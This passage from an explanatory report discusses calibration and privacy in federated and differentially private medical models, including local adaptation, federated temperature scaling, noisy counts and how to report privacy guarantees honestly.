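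Local adaptation starts from the finished shared model and continues training on one client's data. Yu and colleagues tried retraining all the parameters, retraining only the top layer, and keeping the adapted model's outputs close to the shared model's. A fourth technique adds a penalty for changing the parameters that matter most to everyone else:

loss = usual loss on the client's data + Σ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (Aᵢ − Gᵢ)²

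Here Gᵢ is a parameter of the shared model, Aᵢ is its adapted value, Fᵢ measures how much the shared model relies on that parameter, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This technique worked best for the private model among users whose own models were poor.

On average, adaptation raised the private model's accuracy by 2.1 points, more than the 1.4 points it had lost to clipping and noise. The table's last column probably overstates the benefit of adaptation somewhat, because it appears to use whichever technique did best for each user on the test posts, while a real user would have to choose one in advance.

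Adaptation uses none of the shared privacy budget if the adapted model never leaves the client. Only the owner sees a model adapted on a phone, but one adapted in a hospital may memorise local patients' data, and the hospital can't safely pass it on without a separate privacy guarantee for that model.

*FL-GUARD* (2024) moves adaptation into training. Each client keeps an adapted model alongside the shared one and updates both in every round. If the shared model does much worse on a client's data than that client's own best model, the method reduces the shared model's influence on the adapted one.

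### Miscalibration before any noise

Two equally large hospitals treat heart failure patients whose records look the same. About a month later, 90% of hospital A's patients have stayed out of hospital, compared with 50% of hospital B's, perhaps because B's patients have less help at home. The average across both hospitals is 70%.

Each hospital trains its copy of the model until it fits its own patients. Hospital A's copy reaches log-odds of 2.20, a probability of 90%, and hospital B's reaches 0, a probability of 50%. The server averages the log-odds to 1.10, a probability of 75%. The true average is 70%, so the shared model is 5 points overconfident even without clipping or added noise. If the two rates were 99% and 41%, the true average would still be 70%, but the shared model would give 89%. The error comes from averaging parameters after long local training. If the hospitals sent an update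 after every small step, the model would settle at 70%.

Clipping adds to the problem when one client differs from the rest. Suppose nine hospitals have a rate of 90% and one has 50%. The true overall rate is 86%, and plain averaging of the hospitals' log-odds gives 88%. If the server clips each update to 0.1 in log-odds, the unusual hospital can lower the shared estimate only slightly, and the model settles at 90%. Patients at that hospital would hear that they have a 90% chance when their chance is 50%.

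Chu, Han and colleagues (2024) measured how differences between clients affect calibration, without any privacy mechanism, in *Unlocking the Potential of Model Calibration in Federated Learning*. They split CIFAR-10, a set of photos of everyday objects, among 50 clients and made the mix of objects differ more and more between clients. ECE is given as a percentage, so 5.5% is the same as 0.055.

| How the data were spread | Accuracy | ECE |
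|---|---|---|
| All in one place | 84.2% | 5.5% |
| 50 clients with the same mix | 80.2% | 7.6% |
| Somewhat different mixes | 78.8% | 9.7% |
| Very different mixes | 64.9% | 12.6% |
| Most different mixes | 59.8% | 14.3% |

Without any privacy mechanism, ECE rose at every step, nearly doubling from clients with the same mix to clients with the most different mixes. Accuracy also fell by 24 points, which may account for part of the rise. Researchers who attribute a federated model's overconfidence to privacy therefore still need a non-private federated model for comparison.

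### Correcting confidence across many clients

Maddock and colleagues studied how clients can work together to correct a finished model's confidence. They measured classwise calibration error, which compares the stated probability of each possible answer, or class, with how often that answer is right, then averages the gaps over all classes. The figures are therefore not comparable with ECE, which checks only the top answer, and they shrink as the number of classes grows.

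In federated temperature scaling, each client sets aside a tenth of its data for calibration. In each of 12 rounds, a sample of clients each fit a temperature to their own calibration data, and the server averages the results. The protocol also clips each client's contribution and adds noise to provide user-level privacy.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients whose photos differed greatly. Binning replaces each probability the model gives with the observed frequency among similar predictions. The weighted version mixes that frequency with the model's original probability, giving the frequency more weight as the number of examples grows. FedCal, an earlier method by other researchers, fits a small neural network.

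| Correction | Classwise error, no privacy | Classwise error, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.11% | 8.11% |
| Temperature scaling | 2.43% | 4.42% |
| Weighted binning | 2.50% | 3.09% |
| A scale and an offset for each class | 3.78% | 4.12% |
| FedCal | 4.39% | 10.00% |

Private temperature scaling removed almost half the error. FedCal, which had the most parameters to protect, did worse than no correction and lowered accuracy. An error of 10% is exactly what a model would get by giving all ten classes a probability of zero, which suggests that the noise broke the correction completely.

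Weighted binning beat temperature scaling here, but Maddock and colleagues recommend temperature scaling under privacy because it was more reliable across datasets and can't change which answer the model ranks first. Unweighted binning often reduced accuracy. A client with photos of only two kinds of object learned a correction that worked for those two but made predictions worse for the others.

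The gains also varied by dataset. Private temperature scaling cut calibration error by more than half on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but changed it by less than a tenth on the other five datasets. Most of those models had little error to remove. On photos of house numbers, however, weighted binning without privacy reduced the error from 2.05% to 1.48%, while private temperature scaling left it at 2.01%.

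On four of the seven datasets, temperature scaling did slightly better with privacy than without it. Further tests suggest that clipping helped by stopping a client with unusual data from moving the shared temperature too far.

The privacy guarantee of ε = 1 covers only the correction. Maddock and colleagues trained the original models without differential privacy, so the training data had no formal protection, and the experiment doesn't show how well the correction works on a model that clipping has already made overconfident.

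Private recalibration on pooled records keeps the privacy budgets for training and calibration separate by splitting the data record by record. This doesn't work when both stages are private at user level, because each person contributes to both. In the simplest accounting, training at ε = 8 and calibrating at ε = 1 gives each person a total of ε = 9. Reserving some users for calibration alone would avoid adding the budgets but leave fewer users for training.

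### Calibrating during training

Chu and colleagues doubt that correction after training is practical, since privacy rules may leave the server without data to calibrate on. The work by Maddock and colleagues largely answers that objection, because their clients never hand over their calibration data. The method of Chu and colleagues, NUCFL, instead changes what each client minimises during training:

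client's loss = usual loss + β × |share correct − average confidence|

The weight β is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the client's latest update resembles the shared model's last one. Training puts a strong emphasis on calibration for clients whose data resemble everyone else's, and focuses on accuracy for unusual clients.

On CIFAR-100 with data that differed across clients, this lowered ECE from 10.5% to 6.1% and raised accuracy slightly, to 62%. Ordinary training on pooled data had an ECE of 5.8%. Temperature scaling on five images from each client reached 8.2%, and combining that scaling with NUCFL gave 5.9%. On CIFAR-10, when the data mixes differed most across clients, the best version lowered ECE only from 14.3% to 10.1%.

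To check the design, the researchers reversed the weights, and ECE rose to between 13.9% and 16.1%, worse than with no calibration. But using 1 ÷ β as the weight also made the penalty larger for every client, so the larger penalty, rather than the reversed order, may have raised ECE.

Chu and colleagues did not use differential privacy. NUCFL could be combined with it, because the penalty affects only the training on each client, and clipping the finished update would still limit that client's influence. But clipping and noise might undo some of the improvement in calibration.

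### Confidence for unusual clients

Both teams measured the calibration of the shared model on all clients' data combined. Their results don't show whether the model's confidence is accurate for a client whose data is unlike the majority's, and there are reasons to expect that it often isn't. NUCFL applies the smallest calibration penalty to these clients, and a shared temperature is an average that suits the typical client.

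In the two-hospital example, a shared model that gave every patient the correct overall figure of 70% would still be 20 points underconfident at hospital A and 20 points overconfident at hospital B. No single temperature can fix both, because patients at the two hospitals would still get the same score.

Each client could fit its own correction and keep it local, using none of the shared privacy budget, but many clients have too little data, as do small groups within one hospital. In a handwriting dataset that Maddock and colleagues used, the average client had 23 images for calibration. If a model is right 84% of the time, 23 examples can estimate its accuracy only to within about 15 points either way, so a client's correction could easily make its confidence figures worse. A hospital with a few thousand patients could fit a reliable correction, but a phone user or a small clinic probably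 could not.

Local adaptation might help or harm calibration. It would teach hospital B's copy that only half its patients stay out, which corrects the confidence directly. But training for many passes on a few records tends to make a model overconfident. Yu and colleagues trained for 100 passes on each user's posts and measured only accuracy.

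## Checking advice and privacy claims

To correct a shared model's confidence for a small clinic or an unusual group of patients, a hospital must first check it against records of patients whose outcomes it already knows. Publishing exact results from those records, or adjusting a model to fit them, may reveal something about those patients, so the check needs its own privacy budget to protect them.

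### Counting with noise

Suppose a model tells some heart failure patients that they have a 90% chance of staying out of hospital. To check this, the hospital counts how many of those patients stayed out and how many came back. Each patient changes only one of these counts, by 1, so the hospital can protect everybody by adding random noise to every count. The noise comes from the Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero, and has a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε, where ε is the privacy parameter. At ε = 0.5 that is 2.83 people whatever the size of the count, which is 0.3% of a group of 1,000 people but 14% of a group of 20.

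Now suppose that only 75% of these patients really stay out, so the model is 15 points overconfident. The table shows the typical error in the measured share at ε = 0.5. Part of this error comes from the noise. The rest is sampling error, which would exist without any privacy protection because the test includes only some of the patients the model will ever advise.

| Patients in the bin | Error from noise | Error from chance | Both together |
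|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 points | 10 points | 15 points |
| 100 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

With 100 patients, the overconfidence is three times the typical error, so the hospital would usually notice it, but with 20 the error is as large as the overconfidence. As a bin grows, noise matters less relative to chance, because the effect of noise on the share shrinks in proportion to the number of patients, while the effect of chance shrinks only with the square root. Noise is the larger source of error only in bins of fewer than about 27 patients at ε = 0.5, or about 670 at ε = 0.1. In bigger bins, the hospital would gain more from finding extra patients than from weakening the privacy guarantee.

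Near and Darais show the same effect in a count of residents by race in one US Census district in Massachusetts. At ε = 1, the margin of error for the smallest group, American Indians, was larger than the group, while for the largest groups it was tiny. Noise can also make a small count negative, but they warn against changing negative counts to zero because this introduces a bias. At ε = 0.5, an empty bin would then show one person on average, so a hospital that splits a small group into many bins could end up counting a noticeable number of patients who don't exist.

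### A separate correction for each group

If the hospital finds a problem, it can retrain the model with one of the methods that protect small groups during training. But retraining uses the same patients' records again, so its ε adds to the first model's. Correcting the confidence figures afterwards adds much less to the total ε.

The hospital can correct the prediction for each group separately by replacing the model's 90% with the share of that group who stayed out. Adding groups uses no more of the privacy budget as long as each patient belongs to only one group. A patient aged 85 appears in one count for people over 80 and in none for younger people, so the whole set of counts satisfies ε = 0.5.

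Privacy makes the corrections less accurate, especially for the smallest groups. Suppose the model is 5 points overconfident for two groups, with 1,000 patients in one bin and 20 in the other. The correction cuts the first group's error to about 1 point but raises the second group's to around 15. The hospital would do better to leave the small group's figure alone, or to move it only part of the way towards the measured share, as the weighted binning tested by Maddock and colleagues does. Neither choice helps much if the small group really is different.

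The hospital needs roughly 100 patients per bin to get each corrected figure right to within about 5 points, so it needs 1,000 patients for ten bins. If the group makes up 1% of all patients, that requires a test set of 100,000. Temperature scaling needs fewer patients because it fits one number per group instead of ten, but a single number can't fix every kind of error.

Two common situations, overlapping groups and repeat visits, increase the noise. A hospital that wants separate tables by age, sex and ethnicity counts every patient three times, so to stay within ε = 0.5 it has to triple the noise, to 8.5 people per count. It can avoid that by combining the three into one table, with a row for women over 80 of each ethnicity and so on, but then each row has fewer patients. The noise also triples if the guarantee covers a whole patient and the hospital counts up to three visits for each.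 Near and Darais describe the usual remedy of capping the number of visits and discarding the rest. A lower cap reduces the noise but discards the most data from the people who are ill most often.

### Test data that people agree to share

Some patients might let the hospital use their records for testing without a formal privacy guarantee, so that it could count exactly. This would barely change the typical error for a bin of 1,000 patients. For a bin of 20, it would cut the error from 15 points to 10, which is still too large to be of much use. Recruiting more people would help more than exact counting. If 100 patients from the small group agreed, the error would fall to about 4 points.

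Developers can also check a model against consented records repeatedly, because these checks use no privacy budget. But if a developer keeps adjusting the model to the same test patients, it will eventually fit their quirks, and the developer will overestimate how well it does for others.

If the patients who volunteer are more likely to trust the hospital, take their medicines and have help at home, the model will look less overconfident than it is for other patients. Public datasets require no recruitment, but they come from other hospitals, and a correction that works in one hospital can fail in another. Asking for consent does avoid the dispute over web data, because the patients have agreed to this particular use.

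### Measuring unfairness in private records

A hospital may also want to look for unfairness in its records before it trains a model. Vologdin, Tao and Gilad (2026), in *Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy*, score how far a dataset departs from rules such as "income should not depend on sex", then add Laplace noise to the score. They require the score to be zero only if the data satisfy every rule, and never to fall when someone adds a rule. They propose three scores:

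- The strength of the link between group and outcome. The standard statistic for this, mutual information, can change a lot when one person joins the data, so it would need a lot of noise. Vologdin and colleagues replace it with total variation distance, which one person can hardly change.
- The number of records that someone would have to alter to make the data fair, which they can only approximate because the exact calculation is too slow.
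- How much the most influential records contribute to the violation.

On five real datasets, the noisy scores stayed close to the exact ones and reliably showed which rules the data violated more. A hospital could use such a score to compare datasets it isn't allowed to inspect.

The first score is less useful for small groups. In its standard form, with two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, total variation distance works out as

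2 × s × (1 − s) × g

where s is the group's share of the data and g is the gap between its outcome rate and everyone else's. If men and women each make up half the patients and their rates differ by 2 points, the score is 0.01. If a group makes up 1% of the patients and its rate differs by 50 points, the score is also 0.01. An auditor who looked only at the score would treat a trivial difference and an enormous one as equally serious, so a hospital still needs counts for each group.

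Vologdin and colleagues also assume that a dataset's labels resemble the answers a reasonable model would give, and so that unfair data predict an unfair model. Private training can break that link, because clipping can harm a group whose records show no unfairness. The finished model therefore needs testing even when its training data score well for fairness.

### Same ε, different amounts of memorising

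If a noisy count has ε = 0.5, we know exactly how much noise it carries, and therefore how well it protects people. In private training, however, developers can reach the same ε with many combinations of batch size, number of steps and noise. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, tested whether models with the same ε also memorise the same amount.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 models on profiles of invented authors, trying 60 combinations of batch size, number of steps and learning rate for each setting. They kept only the models that achieved at least 90% of the best improvement in predicting unseen text, so that none looked private because it had learned nothing. Then they asked each model which genre each author wrote in. Among seven-billion-parameter models trained at ε = 8 on a version of the data expanded fourfold by paraphrasing, some gave the right genre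 for more than 80% of the authors and others for hardly any. The variation grew with larger models, larger datasets and larger ε. It also appeared when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on emails from the company Enron and tried to extract phone numbers and similar details.

Neither result breaks the guarantee, which covers only single records. The paraphrasing put each author's genre in at least four records, and for four records the simplest accounting gives ε = 32. But a person reading "ε = 8" couldn't tell the two kinds of model apart. Hu and colleagues conclude that ε can't serve as a certificate. Even if tests show that one model at ε = 8 doesn't leak private information, another at ε = 4 with different settings might.

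Hu and colleagues also found that larger batches, more steps and higher learning rates were each associated with more memorising at the same ε. Developers often use large batches to make private models more accurate, so part of that improvement may come with less privacy for the people in the data. Hu and colleagues propose rules for choosing settings that consider memorising as well as accuracy. Like most researchers, they did not include the privacy loss from their own search for settings in the stated ε.

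Privacy risk also depends on the text a model saw in pre-training. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) attacked privately fine-tuned language models by guessing whether a text had been in the fine-tuning data and by trying to extract planted phrases. At the same privacy guarantee, the attacks posed a greater risk the more closely the fine-tuning data resembled the pre-training data, even when the two had no text in common. LoRA and similar methods gave the best protection to fine-tuning data that did not resemble the pre-training data.

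In the X-ray experiments, the private models pretrained on similar images were the most accurate. The benchmark did not test medical images, but if its finding holds for them, the pretraining that gives patients the most accurate advice may also give them the weakest privacy protection in practice.

Leakage can also differ between groups, so Suleymanov and colleagues measured it separately for each subgroup. They averaged the share of training members and the share of outsiders that an attack correctly identified, so guessing scores 50%. Estimates for small subgroups are unstable, so they averaged 20 runs and confirmed the pattern with two other attacks. Such tests need the raw records, so the developer usually has to run them.

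### What an honest statement contains

NIST gives the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody could ever re-identify a person in a database. Differential privacy never justifies that promise, because it only limits how much one person's data can change the odds of any given output. A developer can mislead people more subtly by publishing an accurate ε and leaving out what it applies to. The table lists what users need to know and compares it with Near and Darais's 2023 draft for NIST.

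| What to state | What its absence can hide | Advice in the NIST draft |
|---|---|---|
| ε | A guarantee too weak to matter | At most 1 is strong in most cases; larger values are less clear |
| δ | A small ε obtained by choosing a large δ | Compare guarantees only at equal δ, usually 10⁻⁵ |
| Unit of privacy | Protection for one visit, not for the patient | Protect everything a person contributed, by default |
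| Data covered | Pre-training text or other releases with no protection | Privacy in one release doesn't protect another from the same data |
| Losses by group | Poor advice for a small group behind a good average | Noise affects smaller groups more |

The second row is easy to exploit. Near and Darais describe a guarantee that a developer can truthfully report as ε = 1.45 with δ = 10⁻², or as ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰. They recommend also publishing the original figures so that others can do the conversion. They usually choose δ = 10⁻⁵, even though it may look too large for a dataset of a million patients, because they consider the size of δ less critical for guarantees that come from Gaussian noise, which can't fail by publishing somebody's record outright.

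*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) recommends replacing ε and δ with a single number, μ. An attacker trying to work out whether a person was in the data faces a task at least as hard as telling apart two bell curves whose centres are μ standard deviations apart. At δ = 10⁻⁵, ε = 2 corresponds to a μ of about 0.5 and ε = 8 to about 1.7. An attacker who starts with even odds would guess right at most 60% of the time at ε = 2 and 80% at ε = 8, well below the limits that follow from ε alone. A patient could understand these percentages more easily than ε or μ, but the percentages still depend on the unit of privacy.

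In *We Need a Standard*, Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 experts what a privacy label, like a nutrition label on food, should contain. The experts agreed on ε, δ and the unit, and seven thought people too often overlook the unit. One pointed out that companies may claim to protect each user when they really protect each device, as Google's keyboard models do. The experts also wanted information about accuracy and the results of simulated attacks. They less often mentioned which public data the developer used, though this would have shown the gap between private fine-tuning and unprotected pre-training.

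The experts disagreed about whether to publish accuracy figures. One feared that companies would use them to persuade people to give up their privacy. Another warned that someone with rare characteristics might refuse to take part after learning that the noise would drown out their answers. With fewer records, the advice for that person's group could get worse, leading more of the group to refuse. But people in the group are also the most likely to rely on a figure that is wrong for them, and unless someone tells them, they have no reason to get a second opinion. A hospital could address both concerns by publishing the accuracy losses along with the number of extra records that would reduce them.

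A statement for the hospital's model might read: "The hospital fine-tuned this model on the discharge notes of 50,000 patients, with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for all of one patient's notes together. The guarantee does not cover the public text used in pre-training, the 60 trial runs used to choose settings, or anything you type. Privacy lowered accuracy from 90% to 87% for most patients and from 80% to 70% for the smallest group. When the model gives patients in that group a 90% chance of staying out of hospital, about 75% of them do." The last sentence is the most useful to a patient and the hardest to check. To publish it, the hospital has to use some of its privacy budget or find patients who agree to share their records.

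### Who sets the budget

Developers usually choose ε themselves. Near and Darais call the right choice an open question and note that many organisations have used values between 1 and 20. The 2020 US census used 19.61, and *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) tries to explain what that figure means. Since 4 June 2026, an order in the US Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) has barred the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding noise to the statistics they publish. They must round or combine figures instead, or withhold them as a last resort. The order does not govern AI models. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that noise had raised concerns about accuracy and trust, and acknowledges that the permitted methods can reduce detail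 for small areas and groups. Dwork, a pioneer of differential privacy, argues in *An American privacy emergency* (2026) that the order will make official statistics less useful, less private or both. Other leading researchers co-signed the post. It gives the example of a county with four beer businesses, two in each of two towns. Even if the agencies publish only combined totals, someone can compare overlapping totals and work out the size of each firm's workforce.
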